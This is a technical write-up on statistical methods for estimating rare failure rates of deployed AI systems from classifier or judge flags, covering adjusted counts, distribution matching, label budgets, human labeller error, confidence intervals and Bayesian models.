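But the corrected probability passes one half only at scores that about one in seven million non-failures reach. The extra precision comes from this part of the distribution, and 2,000 labelled non-failures are far too few to check it.

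### Matching score distributions

A mixture model avoids calibrated probabilities and compares distributions of scores directly. Forman proposed one in the same 2005 paper as the adjusted count. Under label shift, the distribution of scores in deployment is a mixture:

deployment scores = p × failure scores + (1 − p) × non-failure scores

He estimated the two distributions on the right by cross-validation and tried each value of p from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.5 percentage points. For each value, he compared the mixture with the observed scores using their cumulative distributions, which give the share of outputs scoring below each point. He plotted one cumulative distribution against the other and chose the p that left the smallest area between the curve and the diagonal, where the two distributions match.

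The mixture model worked well when training positives were scarce. With only ten, its average error over test sets with 5% to 95% positives was about 6 percentage points, and the adjusted count was clearly less accurate. With 200, the two methods were about equally accurate. But the mixture model's estimates were slightly too high, so with 50 training positives it did worse than the adjusted count on test sets with few positives.

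Forman's design is poorly suited to a rate of 0.1%. His grid would give either zero or 5,000 failures per million. He notes that a finer search is possible, but rare failures would still hardly change the cumulative distribution. In the running example, 1,000 failures change it by at most 0.095 percentage points, which is far smaller than the standard error of 1.1 points at the median when the non-fail distribution is estimated from 2,000 labelled non-failures. Forman considered a measure of fit that gives more weight to the tails but rejected it as "not what we need for this application", whereas for rare failures the upper tail matters most.

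HDy, which González-Castro and colleagues introduced in 2013, compares histograms of predicted probabilities. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) gives the calculation. Let aᵢ be the share of validation failures in bin i, bᵢ the share of validation non-failures and uᵢ the share of deployed outputs. HDy picks the p between 0 and 1 that minimises the Hellinger distance,

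√ Σ ( √(p aᵢ + (1 − p) bᵢ) − √uᵢ )²

With two bins divided at the threshold, the best fit is the adjusted count whenever that lies between 0 and 1.

The square roots give more weight to differences in bins that hold few scores. Raising a bin's share from 0.5% to 0.6% adds about 90 times as much to the sum as raising it from 50% to 50.1%. This makes HDy better suited to rare failures than Forman's area measure, provided the bins isolate the upper tail.

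Maletzke and colleagues generalised this approach in 2019 as DyS, which lets the developer choose the distance. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) uses the Topsøe distance because it had given consistently good results, and treats Forman's model as a version of DyS with very many bins. These methods are for two classes. Extensions that build a separate histogram for each class may be unreliable for developers who track several types of failure, because *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that they do not properly measure the distance between distributions.

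### Bins near zero

Igiraneza and colleagues ran HDy with four and eight bins. To see what such bins would do in the running example, we can apply equal-width bins to the half-and-half probabilities, again assuming normal scores. The standard errors below are approximate, include only uncertainty about the non-failures, and ignore the limit at zero:

| Number of bins | Top bin starts at | Expected non-failures in top bin, of 2,000 | Standard error (failures per million) |
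|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 27 | 2,760 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 16 | 2,150 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2 | 940 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 450 |

With four or eight bins, HDy is less precise than counting flags at the original threshold, because the top bin combines the most suspicious outputs with many that are only moderately suspicious.

Narrower bins separate these outputs, but then the validation set has almost no non-failures in the top bin. With 1,000 bins, the top bin starts close to the T50 threshold. Most validation sets would contain no non-failures above that threshold, so HDy has the same problem as a count of flags there.

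Ziegler and Czyż recommend bins that are equally likely in the training data, and these reach the tail sooner. If the developer divided the 2,500 validation scores into ten groups of equal size, the top group would contain about 250 failures and almost no non-failures. It would start at about the T50 threshold, because enrichment has filled the upper tail with failures.

*Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) replaces the histogram with a smooth curve, made by spreading each labelled example over nearby values. This fills empty bins but can also move non-failures into the tail. If the developer smoothed the raw scores with a standard rule-of-thumb width, the apparent false-positive rate at the T50 threshold would rise from 0.010% to about 0.0145% on average. That would lower the estimate by about 90 failures, or 9% of the true number. In any one validation set, the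 height of the curve in the tail would still depend on a handful of non-failures.

### Evidence at 1% and below

The experiments described here provide little evidence about rates as low as 0.1%. Forman tested no rate below 5%, and Saerens and colleagues tested none below 10%. The Reuters experiments drew class shares at random, using a method that would put only about one test set in 200 below 1%, and their averages cover the whole range of shares.

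Alexandari and colleagues reduced one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 10% to 1%. With 8,000 images in each set and bias-corrected calibration, maximum likelihood had a squared error only 14% lower than that of black-box shift estimation. When they raised the class to 90%, maximum likelihood's error was 79% lower. These figures average over all ten classes, so they do not show how accurately either method estimated the rare one. If the error for the rare class was typical of the ten, its estimated share would have been wrong by about 0.19 percentage points, nearly twice the failure rate in the running example.

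Garg and colleagues also tested a rate of 1%, using two overlapping normal distributions, and maximum likelihood was again the most accurate method. But they gave it the exact probabilities, which a developer would have to estimate from labelled data. For rare failures, that estimation is the main source of error.

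## How many labels it takes to pin down the false-positive rate

A developer can reduce the error from the false-positive rate f by labelling more non-failures. The number needed depends on how precisely they need to know f. The relative standard error of a measured f is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false flags in the sample. The running example's classifier falsely flags one non-failure in 200, so 20,000 labelled non-failures would contain about 100 false flags, and the relative standard error would be about 10%.

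That is still too rough, because a 10% error in f changes the estimated prevalence by 56%. If the developer wants a relative standard error of r in p, and f is the only source of uncertainty, the variance formula gives

n₀ = (1 − p)² f(1 − f) / [(t − f)² p² r²]

The developer would need about 447,000 verified non-failures to bring the standard error down to 118 failures, about 12% of the true number. The number needed grows with 1/p², where p is the prevalence, so at a prevalence of 0.01% the same relative precision would take about 45 million, far more than the million outputs in the example.

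Dobi and colleagues explain that this is why they size their validation budgets on the negative side. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. Bollaerts, Rekkas and colleagues (2020) note in *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* that measuring specificity (one minus f) takes very large validation studies, especially for rare diseases.

### The rule of three

A sample with no false flags still puts an upper limit on f. The chance of seeing none among n non-failures is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So f is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

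Suppose the developer wants to show that f is no more than a tenth of the prevalence, or 0.01%. This would take 30,000 labelled non-failures with no false flags. A classifier whose f was exactly 0.01% would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a classifier would need an f of about one in 43,000.

Smaller samples are enough only when failures are common. Zhang and colleagues suggest about 200 human-labelled items to calibrate their order-taking agent's gate. Even if all 200 were non-failures and the gate flagged none, f could be as high as 1.5%. An f that high would matter little for their agent, which failed often, but it is 15 times the failure rate in the running example.

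The 3/n limit is an upper bound on f, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Using 3/n for f in the adjusted count makes failures look too rare. At the strict threshold (t = 0.50, f = 0.0001), a developer who saw no false flags among 2,000 non-failures and used 3/2,000 = 0.15% for f would get about −1,800 failures.

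### Labelling the flags instead

The developer can avoid measuring f by labelling a random sample of the outputs that the classifier flagged in deployment. This gives the precision, the share of flags that are failures. Multiplying the flag rate by the precision gives the share of all outputs that are correctly flagged failures, which is also tp. So

p = q × precision / t

In the example, 15.3% of the 5,895 flags are correct, which is 900 failures. The classifier catches 90% of failures, so there must be 1,000 in total.

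A sample of 400 flags would contain about 61 failures and measure the precision with a relative standard error of 11.8%. If the developer knows t, p has the same relative error. The table compares the labels that each method needs, treating t as known in both cases:

| Relative standard error of p | Non-failures needed to measure f | Flags needed to measure precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24,800 | 22 |
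| 25% | 99,200 | 89 |
| 11.8% | 447,000 | 400 |
| 10% | 620,000 | 555 |

The adjusted count subtracts about 4,995 false flags from the total to get the 900 correct ones. A 2.1% error in the number of false flags is about 105 flags, or 12% of the correct ones. To estimate f that precisely, the developer must observe about 2,230 false flags. Finding each one takes 200 labels, 199 of which go to outputs that the classifier correctly left unflagged. Sampling from the flags skips those outputs and involves no subtraction. It reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/(tp), roughly 1,100 here.

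Bollaerts and colleagues derive this formula and illustrate it with a study of a rare bowel obstruction in 417,997 children in Ottawa. A search of the medical records flagged 185 children (0.044%), with a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 89.3%. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.036%, equal to the study's own figure. This agreement doesn't test the method, because both accuracy figures are consistent with the same 134 correctly flagged children, out of 185 flagged and 150 who had the condition, so the formula had to return 150 cases. The example does show how many labels the formula can save. For a relative standard error of 10% in the prevalence, measuring f would take about 119,000 verified non-cases, while measuring precision would take 38 flagged children.

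The precision must be measured on flags from deployment. In the running example, precision on the enriched validation set is 97.8%, and using that figure would give an estimate of about 6,400 failures. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* adjusts the precision from its case-control data using published disease rates, but a developer would need to know the failure rate already to make the same adjustment.

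With a stricter threshold, the developer can label even fewer flags. At the strict threshold, five in six flags are correct, so labelling 100 of them would give a relative standard error of about 4.5% if t is known. But the developer would then rely on t to account for half of the failures instead of a tenth.

### Recall becomes the weak point

The estimate is inversely proportional to t. If the developer assumes the classifier catches 90% of failures but it catches only 45%, the true number is 2,000 when the developer reports 1,000. The adjusted count is almost as sensitive to this mistake, but at 0.1% the error from f is usually large enough to hide it.

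With 500 labelled failures, the sampling error in t is only about 1.5% of its value. The greater danger is that these failures differ from the ones in deployment because they were found by keyword search or a similar method. The classifier may also miss the failures that such a search misses, in which case the measured t is too high. Labelling more flagged outputs cannot reveal this, because the missed failures are among the unflagged ones.

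Measuring recall on a random sample avoids this selection but yields few failures. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease with a prevalence of 2%. A random sample of 500 patients would contain about ten with the disease, and if the algorithm found nine of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 60% to nearly 100%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding ten failures would take about 10,000 labels. With recall that uncertain, the estimate could range from about 900 to 1,500 failures, even if the developer knew the precision exactly.

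### Which non-failures to label

Some developers will still need f, such as to correct a weekly count without labelling new flags each week. The non-failures they label must resemble those in deployment, because f is an average over many kinds of output. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are rarely harmless content and are typically close to the policy line. Developers like to put such borderline cases in test sets because they reveal a classifier's weaknesses.

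Suppose that 2% of the non-failures in deployment are borderline and the classifier flags 20% of them, while it flags only about 0.1% of the rest. The overall f is 0.5%, as in the running example. The corrected count then depends heavily on how many borderline cases the validation set contains:

| Borderline share of labelled non-failures | Measured f | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
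| 0% | 0.10% | 5,420 |
| 2% (as in deployment) | 0.50% | 1,000 |
| 2.4% | 0.58% | 110 |
| 50% | 10.1% | −118,000 |

These figures ignore sampling error, so a larger validation set would not improve them. Pinterest counts views, so a false flag on a popular post matters more than one on a post that few people saw. If errors are more common on widely viewed posts, an f that isn't weighted by views is wrong even when the sample of posts is random.

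### Dividing labels between the two classes

Lee and colleagues use the adjusted count for language-model judges and also address how to divide a fixed number of labels between failures and non-failures. To compute a 95% interval, they add one imaginary flagged item and one imaginary unflagged item to each labelled class, then apply the variance formula. The added items make intervals more reliable in small samples. In the running example, the interval runs from zero to 0.41%. Before the interval is cut off at zero, the adjustment also moves its centre from 1,000 failures per million to about 430, because even one imaginary false flag makes a large difference.

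Treating failures as the positive class, their rule for the shortest interval is

n₀/n₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √( f/(1 − t) )

where n₀ is the number of labelled non-failures and n₁ the number of labelled failures. The rule assumes that the judge is nearly always right on both classes. The developer takes q from the deployment flags and estimates f and t from a small pilot, such as ten labelled items of each class.

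In simulations, Lee and colleagues gave a judge 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, with t at 90% and f at 30%. They varied the true rate from 0 to 100% in 5-percentage-point steps. The intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every step, and they were shorter with the adaptive split than with an even split.

Correction with few labels can still make results worse. On Chatbot Arena, the uncorrected win rates from the judge GPT-4.1 put six models in the right order in 86% of random splits of the data. This fell to 46% after correction using 10% of the data as labels. With 40% of the data as labels, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the uncorrected rates.

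As failures become rarer, Lee and colleagues' rule puts a growing share of the labels on non-failures, but only up to a point. The rule uses q where the exact optimum depends on p, and q never falls below f however rare failures become. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the exact optimum, which requires knowing p:

n₀/n₁ = (1 − p)√(f(1 − f)) / [ p√(t(1 − t)) ]

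For the running example's classifier, the two formulas give these numbers of non-failures for each failure:

| True prevalence | Lee and colleagues' rule | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 16 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 235 |
| 0.01% | 44 | 2,350 |

In practice, the rule does almost as well as the exact optimum. With 2,500 labels at a prevalence of 0.1%, the rule would label about 65 failures and 2,435 non-failures, for a standard error of about 1,600 failures per million. The exact optimum would lower the standard error to about 1,580, but it would label only 11 failures, which would hardly test whether t is right. The original split of 500 failures and 2,000 non-failures gives 1,763. No split of 2,500 labels can measure a rate of 0.1% usefully, because that rate is 1,000 failures per million and even the lowest standard error is larger.

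A developer could also skip the judge and use the same number of labels on randomly chosen outputs. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which calibrating a judge gives a lower variance than this. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro exam questions. Calibration saved labels for only six of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, and for none on a harder benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as grading the answers directly.

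In the running example, reaching a relative standard error of 12% would take about 72,000 labels by reading random outputs and about 450,000 by measuring t and f. At the strict threshold, measuring t and f would take only about 32,000, fewer than reading random outputs. These comparisons leave out the effort of finding labelled failures, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. All three figures are far larger than the 400 labelled flags that would be enough if t were already known.

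### When the labellers make mistakes

All of these label counts assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and reviewers recognise 95% of failures but also mark 1% of non-failures as failures. In a million random outputs, they would report 950 real failures and 9,990 false ones, giving an apparent failure rate of 1.09%. About 91% of the reported failures would be mistakes. If the developer used them to measure the classifier's recall, a classifier that caught 90% of real failures would appear to catch about 8%, provided that it and the reviewers made their mistakes independently.

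If reviewers overlook 30% of the failures in a random sample from deployment, they label those failures as non-failures. The classifier correctly flags most of them, but the developer counts those flags as false. The measured false-positive rate, f, rises from 0.50% to 0.53%, and the adjusted count falls by 30%.

A 1% error rate is not especially high for human reviewers. In tests by Dobi and colleagues, the majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. A single reviewer's rate must therefore have been at least that high on those test sets, though it may be lower on ordinary content.

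Choi and colleagues point out that the developer can correct for human errors with the same formula used for a judge's errors. But this requires knowing the human false-positive rate precisely, so the developer has the same problem with human reviewers as with the classifier. A majority vote of three reviewers would reduce a 1% false-positive rate to about 0.03% if their mistakes were independent, but reviewers often make the same mistakes.

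Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied such shared mistakes in people looking for blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the images showed blasts. On average, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most people make.

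They then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They divided 290 participants among four conditions. In every condition, blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Participants got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers, and blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability on a slider.

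With 20% blasts in the feedback images, individuals missed around 35–40% of blasts and wrongly reported 10–15% of the other cells as blasts. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still left 28% of blasts missed. With 50% blasts in the feedback images, participants missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. Slider answers gave the lowest miss rate among the 20% groups. The researchers recalibrated each person's probabilities, averaged nine of them per image, and recalibrated the averages against the images with known answers, which cut the miss rate to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The known images had the same 20% share of blasts as the unlabelled ones, so the recalibration used the correct prevalence, an advantage that a developer trying to estimate an unknown prevalence would not have.

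Even these error rates are far too high for labelling random outputs when failures are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same crowd would report 910 real failures per million outputs and about 30,000 false ones. If it labelled only the classifier's flags, the estimated number of failures would be about 1,080, close to the true 1,000, because the flags include only 4,995 non-failures that the crowd could mislabel, compared with 999,000 among all outputs. Failures also make up 15% of the flags, which is close to the share of blasts in the experiment. The estimate would be worse if reviewers made more mistakes on flagged outputs, which is likely when many of them are borderline. If reviewers mislabelled 10% of the flagged non-failures and missed no flagged failures, the estimate would be about 1,560.

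The direction of human bias also depends on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) reduced the share of blasts from 50% to 20% during the task without telling participants. Participants who received feedback became more reluctant to report a blast, while those who didn't showed little or no such change. Medical professionals showed the same pattern as novices, though less strongly. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar pattern in a large online study of skin lesions. Without feedback, participants in that study reported slightly more lesions when lesions were rare, but this effect was statistically uncertain.

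Feedback can also make people more willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which a short block with many targets and feedback had this effect, which lasted into later blocks where targets were rare. This helps when missing a failure would do serious harm, but the extra false positives could make an estimate from random outputs much less accurate when failures are rare. Epping and colleagues recommend training labellers on one set of items, in which positives can be common, and measuring with another, in which positives are as rare as in production.

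## Confidence intervals and Bayesian estimates near zero

The estimate needs a range around it, however many labels a developer collects. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions of the whole measurement. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is sound if its coverage is 95%.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the running example that is 1,000 ± 3,455, or from −2,460 to 4,460 failures per million. More than a third of this range is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative. The developer can cut the interval off at zero and report a failure rate between 0 and 0.45%.

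The interval is also symmetric even though the error is skewed. When a validation set has few false flags by chance, both the estimate of the false-positive rate f and the standard error are smaller. With five false flags instead of ten, the estimate is 3,783 and the standard error only about 1,250, so the interval runs from 1,340 to 6,230 and misses the true rate. With 15 false flags, the estimate is too low by about as much, but the standard error is larger, so the interval extends up to 2,440 and includes the true rate. Over many validation sets, about 6.7% of the intervals would lie wholly above the true rate and 0.7% wholly below it, compared with 2.5% on each side for a good method. Overall coverage is about 93%.

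That is tolerable, but at the strict threshold (t = 0.50, f = 0.0001) most validation sets contain no false flags, and the interval then shrinks to roughly 1,060–1,340. Across all the validation sets the developer might have drawn, only about a third of the "95%" intervals at this threshold would contain the true rate.

### Adding imaginary items

In 2014 the statisticians Lang and Reiczigel published an interval that avoids this collapse. It works as follows:

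1. Add one imaginary flagged item and one imaginary unflagged item to each labelled class. In the running example f becomes 11/2,002 and t becomes 451/502.
2. Add about two flagged and two unflagged items to the deployed outputs, which makes no difference when there are a million of them.
3. Compute the adjusted count and its standard error from the new figures.
4. Move the centre by 2z²[p t(1 − t)/n₁ − (1 − p) f(1 − f)/n₀], where z is 1.96 and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and non-failures, including the imaginary ones.
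5. Take 1.96 standard errors on either side and cut the result off at 0 and 100%.

Lee and colleagues use this interval for language-model judges. In the running example, its upper end is about 4,060 failures per million. With no false flags at the strict threshold, f becomes 1/2,002 instead of zero, and the interval widens to 0–2,170, which includes the true rate. This upper end is too cautious because the classifier flagged only 600 outputs at that threshold, and with a recall of 50% these could come from at most about 1,200 failures.

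### Resampling

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a variance formula. The developer resamples the labelled failures, the labelled non-failures and the deployed outputs with replacement, keeping each group at its original size. They then recompute the estimate, and repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

In a 2019 study of confidence intervals, Tasche measured how much this helps. He simulated normally distributed scores with 33 labelled positives, 67 labelled negatives and 500 unlabelled items, 20% of them positive. Intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the labelled data should have contained the true prevalence 90% of the time, but did so only 64–75% of the time, depending on the quantifier. Bootstrapping raised coverage to 91–95% but widened the intervals from about 8 percentage points to between 12 and 17.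 Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulated datasets, so it could be off by several points.

The lowest prevalence tested was 5%. At that prevalence, with a weak classifier, 50 unlabelled items and 100 labelled ones, one version of the adjusted count had an average estimate of 13.4%. In 52% of runs, its estimate was either exactly 0 or 100%, or an impossible value that was clipped to the limit. The bootstrap intervals contained the true prevalence in 98% of runs, but they were 58 percentage points wide on average.

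When failures are rare, the bootstrap has a weakness that these experiments could not show. If the validation set contains no false flags, no resample of it will either, so the estimate of f is zero in every repetition and the interval is as misleadingly narrow as the usual one.

A variant called error-adjusted bootstrapping is worse because it assigns each item a random true label using the precision measured on the labelled data, and precision changes with prevalence. Tasche found that the method's 90% intervals had 93–95% coverage when 33% of the labelled items were positive and the true prevalence was 20%. Coverage fell to 14–22% when 67% of the labelled items were positive. Prevalence changes far more in the running example. In the validation set, 97.8% of flagged items and 2.5% of unflagged items are failures. Applying those shares to deployment gives a failure rate of 3.0%, thirty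 times the true rate.

Tasche also asked whether developers need prediction intervals, which give a range for the share of failures in the particular outputs collected, instead of confidence intervals, which give a range for a system's underlying failure rate. He found that confidence intervals were good enough for most methods even with 50 unlabelled items. The difference is trivial with a million outputs, because at an underlying rate of 0.1% the actual number of failures would typically differ from the expected 1,000 by about 32, far less than a standard error of 1,763.

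### A Bayesian model of the counts

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. The data here are three counts, and each follows a binomial distribution:

flags in deployment ~ Binomial(N, tp + f(1 − p))

false flags in validation ~ Binomial(n₀, f)

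true flags in validation ~ Binomial(n₁, t)

The developer then chooses priors for p, t and f. A common default is the uniform prior, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The posterior is proportional to the priors multiplied by the three binomial probabilities, and software usually approximates it by drawing random samples. The posterior gives no probability to a negative prevalence because the prior gives it none.

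In the running example, the flag rate is known to be very close to 0.59% because there are a million deployed outputs. If p cannot be negative, f cannot be much above 0.59%, because a higher f would have produced more flags. The validation data alone would give a 37% chance that f is above 0.59%. The model excludes those values, so the deployment flags affect its estimate of f as well as its estimate of p.

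With uniform priors, the posterior mean is about 1,570 failures per million. This is higher than the adjusted count of 1,000 for the same reason that clipping biases estimates upward. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 80 to 3,720. The table compares this interval with the others, all in failures per million. The true rate is 1,000 in both columns of intervals.

| Method | Original threshold, 10 false flags | Coverage at original threshold | Strict threshold, no false flags |
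|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | −2,460 to 4,460 | 93% | 1,060 to 1,340 |
| Bootstrap, clipped at zero | 0 to 4,300 | 94% | 1,070 to 1,350 |
| Lang and Reiczigel | 0 to 4,060 | 96% | 0 to 2,170 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 80 to 3,720 | 97% | 60 to 1,220 |

The Bayesian interval does well here, but because it takes the middle 95% of the posterior, it leaves out the lowest 2.5% and can never include zero. It would therefore always be wrong if the system had no failures. The shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior is a better choice near zero. In the running example, that range is 0 to about 3,390.

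Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested this model on almost a million simulated datasets, using the shortest interval. The Bayesian intervals and Lang and Reiczigel's intervals both had coverage close to 95%, and the Bayesian ones were slightly shorter. Four older methods had coverage well below 95%: three that treat t and f as known, and the interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed with their estimator. But the researchers drew the true prevalence evenly from 0 to 100% for 1,000 scenarios, so only about one scenario would have had a prevalence of 0.1% or less, and the results are therefore evidence about coverage for common conditions rather than rare ones.

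They also suggest that an impossible estimate may mean the validation data do not match the population, in which case it may be better not to correct until the cause is clear. When failures are rare, however, an impossible estimate is only weak evidence of a mismatch. In the running example, the estimate is negative 30% of the time even when nothing is wrong.

### How far the prior moves the answer

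A uniform prior on p is a strange description of a deployed AI system, since it makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below. A developer might prefer a prior concentrated near zero. The table uses priors whose density falls off exponentially from zero, and leaves the data and the priors on t and f unchanged:

| Prior on p | Prior mean (failures per million) | Posterior mean | Middle 95% of posterior |
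|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 500,000 | 1,570 | 80 to 3,720 |
| Near zero, mean 0.1% | 1,000 | 830 | 30 to 2,600 |
| Near zero, mean 0.01% | 100 | 103 | 3 to 380 |

The developer who expected 100 failures per million gets an estimate of 103. The validation set is too small to move the estimate much, so the posterior is nearly the same as the prior, and its interval excludes the true rate. The prior with a mean of 0.1% does better mainly because its mean happens to equal the true rate. Readers of a Bayesian estimate of a rare failure rate would need to see the prior, and preferably the result under a second prior.

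More labels make the estimate less dependent on the prior. With 447,000 labelled non-failures, enough to reduce the error due to f to 118 failures, the posterior means under the three priors would be about 1,000, 980 and 780, so the most optimistic prior would still lower the estimate by about a fifth.

The prior on f also matters when the validation set contains no false flags. At the strict threshold, a uniform prior on f gives a posterior mean of about 720 failures per million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight on values of f close to zero and gives about 910. Neither prior is obviously wrong, but the two estimates differ by almost a fifth of the true rate.

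### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty of them (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times as many people as had been confirmed as cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12–0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from areas with outbreaks were 0.5–1%.

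Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the survey with the three-count model in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. In earlier trials, the test was correct for 399 of 401 people known to be uninfected and 103 of 122 known to be infected. The estimated false-positive rate is therefore 0.5%, as in the running example, but it is based on two false positives.

The adjusted count for these data is 1.2%, and the usual interval runs from 0.2% to 2.1%. Although that interval excludes zero, all 50 positive tests could be false positives. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would account for them, and at that rate a trial of 401 uninfected people would produce two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time. With uniform priors, Gelman and Carpenter's shortest 95% interval was 0 to 1.8%. They concluded that the data "do not supply strong evidence of a substantial prevalence".

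The gap between 0–1.8% and 2.5–4.2% is only partly due to the test, because this model also left out the population weighting. Gelman's earlier post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), gives a closer comparison. The survey team's interval was 0.7–1.8% and his was 0.3–2.4%. Most of the extra width came from allowing the test's accuracy to differ between laboratories.

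The survey team later added validation data, bringing the total to 13 studies of the false-positive rate and three of the true-positive rate. The studies disagreed by more than chance would explain, so Gelman and Carpenter used a hierarchical model instead of pooling them. The model gives each study its own true-positive and false-positive rates and estimates how much these vary. With a weak prior on that variation, the 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Three studies were too few to show how much the true-positive rate varies, so the model could not exclude a rate below 10%. A prior that assumed less variation narrowed the interval to 0.1–2.1%.

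Their central estimate was about 1.6% under each of these priors, and the choice of prior mainly affected the top of the interval. A developer who measures a judge's recall on only two or three models and then applies it to another would have the same problem, and would have to assume how much recall varies between models.

### Several classes and several bins

*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2024) extends the three-count model to any number of classes. As in black-box shift estimation, the classifier's outputs need not be accurate or calibrated. The model needs only a table of how often the classifier gave each answer for each true class, plus how often it gave each answer in deployment. These counts contain everything the model can use from the classifier's answers, so fitting it takes no longer for a million outputs than for a thousand.

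The Bayesian model has its main advantage when a classifier barely distinguishes two classes. In one simulation with three classes, the classifier's outputs were almost the same for the second and third. From 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, the Bayesian model estimated the share of the first class well and gave wide ranges for the other two. Bootstrapped versions of three matrix-based methods did poorly on all three classes, and two of them often produced negative shares. The bootstrap results became stable with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled items. The Bayesian model's single estimates were about as accurate as those of the matrix methods in most settings.

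Ziegler and Czyż recommend a uniform prior over the class shares when nothing better is available. This prior can inflate the estimated failure rate when a developer tracks many types of rare failure. With 20 types of failure and one class of non-failures, a uniform prior over the 21 shares has an expected total failure rate of 95%. If the running example's classifier flagged every type equally well, this prior would raise the posterior mean for the total from 1,570 to about 4,700 failures per million. A prior set directly on the total failure rate would avoid this problem.

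They checked coverage in 200 simulations with two classes whose scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Models that sorted the scores into five or ten bins had about the right coverage. A model that wrongly assumed normal scores gave intervals that were too narrow and centred on the wrong value. Binning protects against that mistake but loses some precision. They did not test rare classes. The smallest class share in their main simulations was 2.5%, which is 25 times the failure rate in the running example.

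Igiraneza and colleagues also use bins in their method, Precise Quantifier. It estimates the prevalence together with the shares of failures and non-failures that fall in each bin, so the interval reflects uncertainty in all of them. They set the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of validation items. Most of their tests used eight bins, because 16 or 32 sometimes reduced coverage. With a good classifier, the method's 90% intervals were narrower than those of bootstrapped expectation-maximisation and still had adequate coverage.

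That advantage appeared when the validation set was more than half the size of the unlabelled set, whereas in the running example it is 1/400 of the size. The coverage figures are also averages over 101 prevalences from 0 to 100%. The comparison included Ziegler and Czyż's model, using the middle 90% of its posterior, which can never include exactly 0 or 100%. Missing every time at those two prevalences would lower average coverage by only about two points, so a method's intervals could always miss the true rate for a system without failures and the method would still look sound on average.

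### Asking the same judge several times

All of these intervals need labelled data. A developer who has none might ask a language-model judge about each output several times and fit a latent class model to the answers. This model treats the true label as unknown and assumes that the number of "failure" verdicts an output receives follows one binomial distribution for failures and another for non-failures. If each output gets at least three verdicts and the judge flags failures more often than non-failures, the model can in principle recover p, t and f.

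This works only if repeated verdicts on the same output are independent once its true label is fixed. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested that assumption with seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. The verdicts were so strongly correlated that, on the easier of two sets of questions, ten of them carried as much information as one or two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same output, n verdicts are worth

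n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8 the limit is 1.25, however often the developer asks.

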